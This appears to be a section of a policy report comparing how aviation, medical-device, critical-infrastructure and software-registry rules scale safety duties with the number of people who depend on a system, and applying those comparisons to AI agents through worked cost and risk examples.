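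EASA's rules for vertical-takeoff aircraft set numerical safety requirements based on the number of seats. The table shows the requirements for the basic category, where a catastrophic failure usually means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Level A requires the strictest development work.

| Passenger seats | Highest chance of each catastrophic failure, per flight hour | Level of development work |
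|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 in 10 million | C |
| 2 to 6 | 1 in 100 million | B |
| 7 to 9 | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The same control software would therefore need more rigorous engineering in a nine-seater than in a one-seater, even if it did the same job. The limit is a hundred times lower for nine times as many passengers, which is close to the Dutch 1/N².

Seat counts leave out people on the ground. EASA covers them through a separate category for aircraft that fly over congested areas or carry passengers commercially. These aircraft must meet the limit of one in a billion however few seats they have. EASA treats even a single death as catastrophic in this category, partly because it expects many flights. A similar rule for agents would put the hospital agent in a high tier because of the hospital's patients, even though only a few dozen clerks use it.

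The FAA's failure limits come from a different source. Its 2011 guidance starts from accident records for light single-engine airplanes, which had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. Roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per 100,000 hours, resulted from failures in the airplane's systems. The FAA assumed that an airplane has about ten possible catastrophic failures, so it allowed each a one-in-a-million chance per hour. The limit falls to one in a billion for commuter airplanes, but the airplane classes used to set these limits depend mainly on engines and weight. The FAA says these classes have no direct connection to the newer levels based on seats.

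The evidence a manufacturer must produce can also vary with the size of the airplane. A standard in the American National Standards Institute's catalog offers a simplified safety assessment designed around level 1 and 2 airplanes with conventional systems. If it doesn't suit an airplane, the manufacturer must use a fuller assessment.

Any tier based on numbers gives people a reason to stay just below the boundary. A union of air traffic controllers warned the FAA that manufacturers had already used seat counts to "finesse" other rules. The FAA accepted that some would limit seats to get a lower certification level, but it expected the loss of functionality and profit to discourage them. It also fixes the level when it certifies the design, so an airline can't lower it later by removing a seat, and moving up requires a new certification. An AI agent has no seat count to fix, and a thousand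 more people can come to depend on it without its operator having to apply for approval.

### Less protection for users of small agents

In the worked example, someone who relies on the agent with 2,000 dependents has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 each year. Someone who relies on the agent with a million dependents has a 1 in 46,000 chance of the same loss. Neither may know how many others rely on their agent. It seems unfair to give one of them 460 times as much protection.

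One reason to give a small group less protection is that it costs more per person. For a group of 2,000, a month of safety work costs $7.50 each and lowers their average yearly loss from $10 to $5. If the agent will run for only a year, they would be better off keeping the money. This argument is reasonable for people who chose the agent and could lose some money, but much less convincing for a patient who never chose the hospital's agent and may miss a cancer scan.

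The philosopher John Taurek questioned whether numbers should matter in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of surviving. He reasons that each person stands to lose one life and nobody suffers five deaths, so there is no larger loss to weigh against a smaller one. Taurek also argues that if the person who needs the whole supply owned the drug, they could keep it without wronging the others. He thinks this would be hard to explain if five deaths were a worse outcome that everyone had to prevent.

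Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that giving each person equal weight means saving more people. If one person's life is a reason to act, a second person's life is another reason of the same strength, and ignoring it would treat that person as if they didn't count. People such as the owner of the drug may be allowed to favor their own lives over those of strangers, but it doesn't follow that a bystander with nothing at stake may ignore how many strangers there are.

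Parfit's reply is more useful for safety engineering. On Taurek's view, a team with one spare month would have no reason to spend it on an agent that a million people depend on rather than one that 2,000 depend on, if the possible harm to each person were the same. Taurek does allow for public policies that favor larger groups. In his example, a coast guard captain can evacuate only one end of an island before a volcano erupts. The boat exists to serve all the islanders, and each of them might agree in advance that it should go to the larger group, since that gives each a better chance of rescue. A regulator is in much the same position as the captain.

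T. M. Scanlon accepts that numbers can matter but limits how people may add up harms. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he judges a principle by the complaints that individuals could make against it. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon holds that the station must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. When the harms are equally serious, Scanlon favors saving more people, because otherwise an additional person could object that their life made no difference to the decision.

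The effort formula can conflict with this. If the recipe agent grows to 20 million users, their spoiled dinners add up to $200 million, twice the $100 million at stake for the ten ventilator patients. The formula then gives the recipe agent a month more work than the ventilator agent. Scanlon's view would rule that out, since no cook with a ruined dinner has a complaint comparable to that of a patient who can't breathe. An operator who agrees can count serious harms separately and leave the dinners out.

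### A limit on each person's risk

Engineers can answer much of the objection without settling the philosophical question. They set a maximum risk that applies to every person, then ask for more safety work as the number of people who depend on the agent grows.

HSE does roughly this, starting from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It generally considers a yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 1,000 for workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. No benefit to others would normally justify exceeding these limits. Below them, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which involves comparing costs and benefits. HSE would not usually ask for further reductions once the risk is down to about one in a million.

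An agent's operator would do the amount of work given by the effort formula or the amount needed to meet the individual limit, whichever is larger. Meeting a limit of p_max takes (1/k) · ln(p0/p_max) months, regardless of N.

HSE's risk limit for the public can require more work than the effort formula recommends, even when few people depend on the agent. Suppose each of the ventilator agent's ten patients starts with a 1% chance per year of dying from a fault. The formula recommends 5.5 months of work, which lowers the risk to about one in 4,600. That is still above the limit, which takes 6.6 months to meet. The extra 1.1 months cost about $17,000.

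The limit should cover only serious harm. If a rule also capped the chance of losing $1,000 at one in 1,000 per year, every agent in the earlier example would need at least 3.3 months of work, which would cost about $50,000. For an agent with a single user, that is fifty times the loss the work is meant to prevent. Someone whose email agent can at worst make them miss a dinner doesn't need this protection.

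The limit also has to apply to the people at greatest risk, not to the average user. Suppose a million people depend on an agent, and 1,000 of them have records with an unusual date format that gives each a 1% chance per year of missing urgent treatment. Their risk adds only one in 100,000 to the average annual risk. HSE faced a similar problem with domestic gas, which killed only about one person in 1.5 million per year in the late 1990s. It still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants at greater risk.

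HSE reports that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because concern about large accidents often matters more and because most industries do much better than the limits require. Construction, for example, had about one death per 21,000 workers in 1999/2000. For an AI agent that many people depend on, the duties that grow with the number of people would probably also matter more than the individual limits.

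Suppose one fault could kill all 10,000 people who depend on an agent. HSE's individual limit for the public would allow this once in 10,000 years. Its figure for 50 deaths, scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, would allow it once in a million years. If each month of work halves the failure rate, meeting the stricter limit takes another 6.6 months. The Dutch formula would allow it once in 100 billion years, and no operator could show that an agent was that reliable. A regulator could more easily check whether the operator has built the agent so that no single fault can reach all 10,000 people.

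## How medical device rules set tiers by harm to one patient

Medical device law requires more safety work when a device could harm a patient more severely, but rarely when more patients use it. A heart pump gets the same class whether its maker sells it to one hospital or a thousand. The few provisions that depend on the number of patients mostly reduce the requirements for devices that very few patients use.

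### The three US classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices into about 1,700 types and put each type in one of three classes. It starts from the intended use, which is what the manufacturer offers the device for. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, which is for cutting tissue. If the label says the scalpel is for cutting the cornea, FDA considers that narrower use. It then considers how much risk the device poses to the patient or user.

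| Class | Why a device belongs there | What the manufacturer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate risk | Follow general controls, such as registering, keeping to good manufacturing practice and reporting injuries | Manual toothbrush |
| II | General controls are not enough, but FDA knows enough to write specific ones | Also follow special controls, such as performance standards or a patient registry | Mercury thermometer |
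| III | The device sustains life, prevents impairment of health or may pose an unreasonable risk, and other controls are not enough | Also obtain premarket approval | Pacemaker |

Most Class II devices and about a quarter of Class I devices need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Premarket approval is much harder to get because the manufacturer must provide scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

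A device can also be placed in Class III because too little is known about it. According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, a device that doesn't belong to a type sold before May 1976 goes into Class III automatically. A manufacturer with a new but fairly safe product can ask for a lower class through the De Novo process. An unfamiliar kind of AI agent could therefore start in Class III, the highest class, even if it served only one patient, while a familiar kind could serve a million and stay in Class II.

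Regulators don't list the number of patients as a factor in classifying devices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of safety and effectiveness* (2012) requires FDA to consider the people a device is for and the conditions of its use, including whether the patients are children or adults and whether a nurse or the patient operates the device. The list is open-ended, so FDA could also consider the number of patients, but it doesn't have to.

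### Three classes of medical software

Software that is part of a medical device, or is itself a medical device, also gets a class under IEC 62304. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Regulators in the US, the EU and Britain recognize it.

The developer assumes that the software will fail, then works out what could happen to someone as a result, taking into account protections outside the software. If those protections leave no unacceptable risk, the software is in Class A. Otherwise, it is in Class B if the worst possible result is a minor injury, and in Class C if it is death or a serious injury. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* defines a serious injury as one that threatens life or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent harm.

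For example, software that controls how much morphine a pump delivers is in Class C if an overdose could kill the patient. If a mechanical limiter on the pump makes a dangerous dose impossible, the same software could drop to a lower class.

| Work | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work, write requirements, test the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design the architecture, check each unit of code, test how the units work together | No | Yes | Yes |
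| Write a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |

Moving from class A to class B is the expensive step. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, a paper on software for checking a radiotherapy machine, describes a major difference in time and cost between the two classes.

The assumption that software will fail suits AI agents, since nobody can yet calculate how often a language model will make a particular mistake. It also means that the software's class depends on how badly a failure would harm a patient, so nobody has to estimate how many patients it would affect.

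### The draft second edition

The IEC is working on a second edition that would replace the three classes with two "software process rigor levels". Level I would roughly correspond to Class A, and Level II to Classes B and C. According to *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Kaestner and Furlong, software would qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Kaestner has helped write the standard since 2013, but the wording may still change.

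The draft also separates defects from failures. Developers must still assume that their software contains defects, but they can argue that a defect is unlikely to cause a failure. If they can't put a number on that likelihood, they should assume the highest level.

The main complaint comes from makers of Class B software. Mannion (2025), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, warns that the change effectively moves all Class B software into Class C and adds "a large number of requirements". A company whose software could at worst cause a bruise would have to document it as thoroughly as one whose software could kill, including a detailed design for each unit. Kaestner and Furlong list static code review (checking the code without running it) as a new Level II duty, and they expect Level I requirements to become somewhat stricter.

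The complaint may prove too broad, because some Class B software could qualify for Level I if its developer can show that harm is very unlikely. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, reports that there is also discussion of letting manufacturers keep something like the old split between B and C inside Level II. That would preserve most of the present difference in work but undo much of the simplification.

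The IEC had not published the second edition by December 2026. In July the Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) still described it as a draft on October 22. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* says the final draft stage started in May 2026, but the project record in *IEC 62304 ED2*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists another committee draft as due that month. Kaestner recalls in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that a previous attempt stalled because the main parties couldn't agree.

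The draft covers all health software, not just medical devices. The British standards body BSI includes hospital information systems among the examples on its page for the draft, *Medical device software*, so the agent that books appointments for 600,000 residents could come under the standard. It would probably be in Level II, because a wrong date can delay a cancer scan, but it would also be in Level II if it served only a village clinic.

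### Exemptions for very small numbers

US law does count patients in the humanitarian device exemption, which Congress created in 1990 for rare conditions. A device can qualify if it treats or diagnoses a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people in the US per year and no comparable device is on sale. Congress raised the limit from fewer than 4,000 people in December 2016, according to FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designation Program*.

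The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the device is effective. According to FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, it must instead show that the device poses no unreasonable or significant risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of injury. The manufacturer must state on the label that the device's effectiveness has not been demonstrated. Only facilities with an institutional review board, a committee that protects patients in research, may use the device.

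The 8,000 limit applies to the number of people with the condition. A device that serves 300 of the millions of Americans with diabetes doesn't qualify, but a device for every patient with a rare disease can. The limit is also annual, so if a company sold a ten-year implant to 8,000 new patients each year, 80,000 people would eventually depend on it.

Selling more devices doesn't bring stricter safety duties either. Most humanitarian devices can't be sold at a profit, but FDA allows it for some, including many devices for children, up to the number needed to treat 8,000 people a year. In an example from FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*, a treatment that takes two devices per patient would have a limit of 16,000 devices. A company that passes its limit can keep selling the device, but it can't profit from those further sales for the rest of the year.

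The custom device exemption covers much smaller numbers, up to five units of a type per year. The manufacturer must make each device to a doctor's order, for a very rare condition or an unusual need of the doctor's own. FDA's *Custom Device Exemption* (2014) interprets the five-unit limit as five new patients or five new doctors. Two artificial knees for the same patient count as one unit if the doctor orders them together and returns or destroys any spares.

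Custom devices are exempt from premarket approval and mandatory performance standards. All other requirements still apply, including design controls, labeling and injury reports. A device that a company could test in a clinical study doesn't qualify as custom, even if only one patient wants it.

### Why small numbers lower the burden

Both exemptions exist because trials on so few patients are impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a serious complication affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 patients without a single case. For a condition with 8,000 new patients a year, that is more than a third of a year's patients. For a custom device with five new patients a year, enrolling that many would take 600 years.

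The effort formula also assigns less work for small groups, but its reason is that there is less total harm to prevent. The two approaches often give different results. For a device used by 300 people with diabetes, the formula would assign less work than for one with many users. FDA would not lower its requirements, because the company could recruit other people with diabetes for a trial. For a rare-disease device whose failure could kill all 8,000 patients, the formula would assign a lot of work, while FDA might still approve the device without proof that it is effective.

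These exemptions are therefore a poor precedent for loosening requirements on AI agents with few users. An operator can test an email agent on thousands of invented inboxes even if it has only one user. The case for an exemption is stronger when the evidence has to come from real people, as with an agent that coaches patients with a rare disease through their symptoms.

### Blood tests, surveillance and recalls

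The EU's 2017 regulation on diagnostic tests sorts them into four classes, from A to D, based on the risk to public health and to the person tested. Class D, the strictest, includes tests that check donated blood for infections such as HIV, as well as tests for life-threatening diseases that are likely to spread. Tests for cancer are generally in Class C. A missed cancer harms the person tested, while a missed HIV infection in donated blood can reach several recipients, who may then infect others.

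Class D thus protects people who never took the test, as a rule based on the number of dependents would. But the number of tests sold doesn't affect the class. A blood-screening kit that a small clinic uses on 500 donations a year is in Class D, while a cancer test that five million people take is in Class C. A similar rule could put an AI agent in a higher tier if its mistakes can spread to other people or systems, without anyone having to count them.

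The number of people at risk has some influence on the rules once a device is on sale. US law lets FDA order a manufacturer to study a Class II or III device after launch. The grounds include expected significant use in children, the harm a failure could do, and whether the device is a long-term implant. In the EU, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if it is a serious public health threat, which covers imminent risks of significant illness or death.

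When a company recalls a device in the US, FDA evaluates how serious the hazard is, how likely it is to hurt someone and which groups are at greatest risk. The recall's class depends on the likelihood and seriousness of harm to the people exposed. The company must also report how many units it made and roughly how many it distributed, which helps it and FDA plan the recall. A defect that could kill can put a recall in the most serious class even if the company sold only a dozen units.

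### An insulin agent with 5 or 500,000 patients

Suppose a company builds an AI agent that reads a patient's glucose monitor and recommends insulin doses. Too much insulin can make a patient lose consciousness and die. FDA (2018) put this type of product, called an insulin therapy adjustment device, in Class II.

The special controls in LegalFix's *Insulin therapy adjustment device* require the company to describe what data the agent needs, over what period, and how many readings it takes to make an accurate recommendation. According to FindLaw's *Insulin therapy adjustment device*, the labeling must also describe the device's limitations and explain how to avoid disruptions, such as those from crossing time zones.

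FDA (2023) cleared a dose calculator called BlueStar under this rule. Even software that controls insulin delivery directly can be in Class II, as FDA (2025) confirmed when it cleared the Omnipod 5 pump's algorithm. A device that could cause death can stay out of Class III if FDA considers the special controls sufficient. But under IEC 62304, the agent's software would be in Class C unless something outside it, such as a nurse who checks every dose, reliably prevented serious harm.

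An agent that uses a general-purpose language model to choose doses might differ too much from BlueStar to count as equivalent. The company would then need De Novo classification or premarket approval. It would have to address equivalence whether the agent had five patients or 500,000.

The table assumes that the agent is similar enough to BlueStar and that each patient has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of receiving a dangerous dose.

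| | 5 patients | 500,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| US class | II | II |
| Route to market | 510(k) | 510(k) |
| Software class, with no outside protection | C | C |
| Humanitarian exemption | No, diabetes is too common | No, diabetes is too common |
| Custom device exemption | No, the company could run a study | No, the company could run a study |
| Patients who receive a dangerous dose | One every 2,000 years | 50 per year |
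| Patients whom one bad update could reach | 5 | 500,000 |

Equal requirements protect the five patients, who could die from an overdose as easily as anyone else. But if meeting those requirements costs $500,000, or $100,000 per patient, the company would probably never build the agent for them.

If the starting risk and costs are the same as for the ventilator agent, the effort formula gives 4.5 months of work for the agent with five patients, or 6.6 months with the limit on individual risk, and 21 months for the agent with 500,000. The device rules place no extra duty on the larger agent's maker to prepare for a night on which every patient gets the wrong dose.

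Having more patients does make faults easier to find. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous doses occur less than once per 10,000 patients per year, the company would have to follow 30,000 patients for a year without a dangerous dose. Collecting that much data would take 6,000 years with five patients and 22 days with 500,000. But if the true rate is one in 10,000 per year, about three patients will receive a dangerous dose during those 22 days.

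## How infrastructure and software rules count the people served

The maker of an insulin agent must do the same safety work whether the agent serves 5 patients or 500,000. Regulators of water, power and finance often take the number served into account, because one fault at a pumping station or payment system can affect everyone who relies on it at once. Some of their rules depend directly on how many people or firms use a service. The main registries for JavaScript and Python code applied a similar rule to volunteer programmers, then later replaced it with one that covers nearly everyone.

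### Critical entities in the EU

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive is meant to keep essential services running through accidents, natural disasters and attacks. It covers 11 sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and food. Each government had until July 17, 2026 to identify its "critical entities", which can be companies or public bodies. An organization qualifies if it provides an essential service, has the infrastructure for that service in the country, and could have an incident with "significant disruptive effects" on its own service or on others that depend on it.

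Article 7 of the European Union's *CER directive* (2022) lists what a government must consider when deciding whether a disruption would be significant.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of users relying on the service | Breadth of dependence |
| How far other sectors depend on the service | Indirect dependence |
| How severe the effects could be, and how long they could last | Mainly depth of dependence |
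| The organization's market share | Breadth, and roughly how many alternatives exist |
| The area affected, including any isolated regions | Breadth and depth |
| The organization's importance to the service, given the alternatives | Depth of dependence |

These criteria are close to what an operator would need to know about an AI agent, but the directive has no formula for combining them and no minimum number of users. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025), governments must consider every criterion but may judge how relevant each one is to the case. A hospital group with 600,000 patients would serve over 40% of Estonia's population and less than 1% of Germany's, so it could easily be critical in Estonia but not in Germany.

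The duties begin ten months after a government notifies the organization. The organization must assess its risks, write a resilience plan that covers matters such as alternative suppliers, and report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Organizations that provide much the same essential service in six or more EU countries fall into a higher tier under the directive, and the Commission can send experts to examine their precautions.

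AI is not one of the directive's 11 sectors. If a government identified a hospital group as critical, the group would have to consider what happens if its booking agent fails, but the company that supplies the agent would have no obligations under the directive. The European Commission points out that governments can add other sectors under national law. A separate directive covers cybersecurity.

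The timetable is also slow for software. The European Union requires governments to update their lists when necessary and at least every four years. A reservoir rarely gains a million customers between reviews, but an AI agent could do so in a few months.

### Customer thresholds in Britain

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover the security of the computers and networks behind essential services. For some services they set fixed numerical thresholds, and an organization that meets the one for its sector is automatically covered.

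| Service | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Drinking water | Supplies 200,000 or more people |
| Electricity supply in Great Britain | Supplies more than 250,000 consumers |
| Electricity networks in Great Britain | Could disrupt supply to more than 250,000 consumers |
| Electricity supply in Northern Ireland | Supplies more than 8,000 consumers |

The water threshold counts people, while the electricity thresholds count consumers, who are usually households or businesses with an account. If all 250,000 consumers were average-sized households, they would contain about 590,000 people. An electricity supplier can therefore serve nearly three times as many people as a water company before the same duties apply.

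Northern Ireland's threshold is far lower than Great Britain's, but each is roughly 1% of the electricity customers in its area. The regulations therefore seem to be based more on a supplier's importance to its region than on the total harm an outage would do. The effort formula adds up the loss to each person, so it would give 8,000 cold homes in Belfast the same weight as 8,000 in Birmingham unless the Belfast homes had worse alternatives.

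The rule for electricity networks comes closest to counting dependents, since it covers everyone whose supply a failure could interrupt, regardless of which company bills them. A comparable rule for the medical supply company would count all 12,000 customers whose orders the agent could misdirect, not just the 41 people who message the agent.

An organization above the threshold must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report significant incidents within 72 hours. The number of users affected helps determine whether an incident is significant. The maximum fine is £17 million. An organization that grows past the threshold must tell its regulator within three months, so it can't leave the check to a periodic review.

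A water company that supplies 199,000 people falls just below the threshold, but a regulator can still designate a smaller company if an incident there could be very disruptive.

A threshold based on the number of people served can miss a supplier used by many small companies. Suppose 20 water companies, each supplying 150,000 people, use the same AI agent to control their pumps. None of the companies meets the threshold, and the agent's maker doesn't supply water, yet one bad update could cut off three million people. The British government tried to close this kind of gap in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, which included a power to designate "critical suppliers" to essential services.

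### Technology suppliers to banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets regulators designate suppliers as critical. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for cloud computing, software, data and similar services. Regulators combine these registers to identify the suppliers whose loss would most disrupt the financial sector.

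Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The first criterion accounts for both the number of financial firms served and the value of their assets. Counting firms alone would give a supplier serving fifty small banks more weight than one serving Europe's five largest.

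Replacing a supplier can be difficult because it has few competitors, its technology is complex, or moving the data would be slow and expensive. DORA therefore takes into account how heavily firms depend on a supplier as well as how many do.

On November 18, 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers, naming 19 suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began with the data in the firms' registers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among the 19. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the rest include data center operators and companies that sell technology specifically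 to the financial industry.

None of the 19 is mainly an AI model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud services. A bank therefore relies on a designated supplier if it runs an agent through one of those services, but not if it buys the same model directly from its developer.

Each designated supplier gets a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort national regulators can make financial firms stop using a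 supplier that ignores them.

The system can count only the dependencies that the registers record. Suppose 30 banks buy customer service agents from ten vendors, and all ten vendors use the same model. A register of direct suppliers would list ten small companies, each serving three of the banks. It would omit the model's developer, on which all 30 banks depend, because no bank has a contract with it.

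DORA tries to address this by counting reliance through subcontractors. However, that requires each bank to know which model its vendor uses, and the vendor may change models more often than the bank updates its register. The model developer could also be a fairly small company that is important, as left-pad was, because many others build on its work.

### Two-factor login for popular packages

These layers are more visible in software registries, but anyone who steals a maintainer's password may be able to publish a malicious update that other people's programs install automatically. Two-factor login makes this harder by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical key.

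npm and PyPI, its equivalent for Python, first imposed two-factor login on the maintainers of their most widely used packages.

| Date | Registry | Who had to use two-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents |
| May 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the top 500 |
| July 2022 (rollout announced) | PyPI | Maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1% by downloads over six months |
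| November 2022 | npm | Maintainers of packages with more than 500 dependents or a million weekly downloads |
| January 2024 | PyPI | Everyone who maintains a project |
| September 2025 (plan announced) | npm | Everyone who publishes a package from their own computer |

PyPI's initial rule covered about 3,500 projects. A project that entered the top 1% kept its critical status even if its downloads later fell. To ease the burden, PyPI offered maintainers 4,000 free security keys donated by Google.

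Some maintainers still objected. Markus Unterwaditzer wrote atomicwrites, a small Python package that millions of computers downloaded each month. When PyPI labeled it critical, he deleted it and uploaded it again to reset its download count. Deleting it also removed the old versions and broke other people's software. He complained that PyPI was using his free time to help a few companies meet their security standards, and said he preferred to worry about such things only when he was paid.

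Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, used two-factor login and thought it sensible, but he was concerned about the principle behind requiring it. A programmer shares some code, strangers decide to rely on it, and their decision then imposes duties on the programmer. Two-factor login takes a few minutes to set up, but a registry that accepts this principle might later ask maintainers of popular packages for security audits or a promise to fix bugs within a week.

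This objection is weaker for most AI agents because their operators charge for them, so each new customer brings money for safety work. It applies fully to someone who publishes a free agent as a hobby and finds a year later that 300 clinics are using it. A rule based on how many people depend on an agent could reasonably put the safety duties on the clinics, or on a company that sells them support, instead of on the hobbyist.

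Extending the two-factor login rule to everyone removed the complaint about popularity at little cost. Suppose two-factor login takes $50 of a maintainer's time per year and cuts the yearly chance of a stolen account from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If a malicious update costs each user $1,000, as in the earlier example, the login saves an average of $0.90 per user per year, so it pays for itself once a package has 56 users. The engineering work in that example, at $15,000 a month, was worth paying for only above about 2,160 users.

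With a break-even point that low, sorting packages into tiers may take more work than it saves, because the registry has to count downloads, handle disputes and deal with people who reset their counts. A rule that covers every package also protects a package before it becomes popular. Under a threshold rule, a little-known package could gain a million indirect users overnight because a popular one started using it, before its maintainer has set up two-factor login.

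In September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud stole npm maintainers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages, which could then infect more maintainers. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. Ordinary accounts matter in such an attack because a little-used package is a good place to start if one of its users also maintains a popular one.

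But two-factor login isn't enough for the most widely used packages. That same month, a maintainer who used it received a fake npm support email and typed his password and login code into a fake website. The attackers then published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. A physical security key would have stopped this, because it works only on the real website, but keys cost money and people lose them.

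A rule for AI agents could divide safeguards in a similar way. It could require every agent to have safeguards that are easy to implement, such as a log of its actions and a confirmation before it deletes anything. More demanding safeguards, such as outside review, could be reserved for agents that many people depend on or that could do serious harm.

### The American debate over AI as critical infrastructure

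The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and AI isn't one of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, argued in August 2026 that it should be. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector to include AI models, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI services.

ARI bases its case on four tests proposed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The tests are whether a sector consists of things that serve a common function, whether its disruption would debilitate the country, whether existing rules fail to manage its risks, and whether it would benefit from closer coordination with the government.

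On disruption, ARI emphasizes that many systems run on models made by a few companies. In July 2025, for example, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the extension for Amazon's coding assistant. The extension had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. That figure doesn't count individual users, and some installations were probably inactive, but a rule based on breadth is supposed to address this kind of shared failure.

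ARI wants the president to designate the sector and appoint a lead agency for it. The government would then identify the "systemically important" organizations in it and give them priority for resources and security standards. ARI also wants AI companies to report cyber incidents, Congress to order audits of data center security, and the Defense Department's research agency to fund better protection. CISA and the government's standards institute would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them and how they could affect health, safety and security. The number of people who depend on a system could influence how it's rated on those effects, but ARI doesn't propose counting them.

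In the United States, designating a sector as critical infrastructure brings it more help than duties. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), former homeland security official Matt Hayden describes free or subsidized benefits such as security software, incident response and threat intelligence. Hayden expects the government to eventually cover the most advanced models, either through a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large roles in AI policy.

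The precedents aren't encouraging for ARI. The White House declined to add space systems as a sector in 2024, and officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense. ARI replies that other agencies already regulated space, while nobody regulates AI's risks on the necessary scale. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the officials' objection, because ARI's own evidence, from fraud detection at banks to maintenance of the power grid, shows that AI is also part of many sectors.

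CISA had begun moving away from broad sectors before ARI published its report. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, wanted to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. In November, CISA had a list of about 100 vital companies for targeted talks about security (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). Such a list is closer to a tier based on dependence than a sector is, because a sector groups a small AI startup with a company whose model runs half the country's hospitals.

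The agency's plans pay less attention to AI than ARI would like. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's October strategy promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers but mentions AI only briefly. The White House is encouraging wider use of AI. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants AI to help defend critical infrastructure, though he has also urged chief executives to monitor the agents they use there.

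### Building in resilience early

In their December 2026 paper for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues focus on infrastructure operators that adopt AI. They want governments and companies to act now, using established methods for introducing new technology safely, before AI is so deeply built into power and water systems that changing course becomes too expensive. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

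Their argument suggests setting a tier by the number of people an agent is expected to serve, not just those it serves today. A utility that tests an agent on 5,000 homes and plans to extend it to two million can still choose a design with manual controls and separate copies for each district. By the time the agent passes a threshold of 250,000 customers, the utility may have removed the manual controls and retrained or dismissed the staff who used them.

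The paper also points out that dependence runs both ways, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A power company that uses a remote AI agent to restore the grid after a blackout could find that the agent's data center, or the connection to it, has lost power too. This loop could make the blackout much longer, but engineers would have to trace the agent's own dependencies to find it, because a count of the company's customers would not reveal it.

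DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator and a Cambridge research initiative, covers the hidden supplier in the example of the 30 banks. It warns that varied direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same models, infrastructure and identity services. It therefore encourages financial firms to look beyond their direct suppliers and to examine each AI system as deployed, including its access and authority, not just the model. The regulator describes the paper as research, so it creates no requirements.

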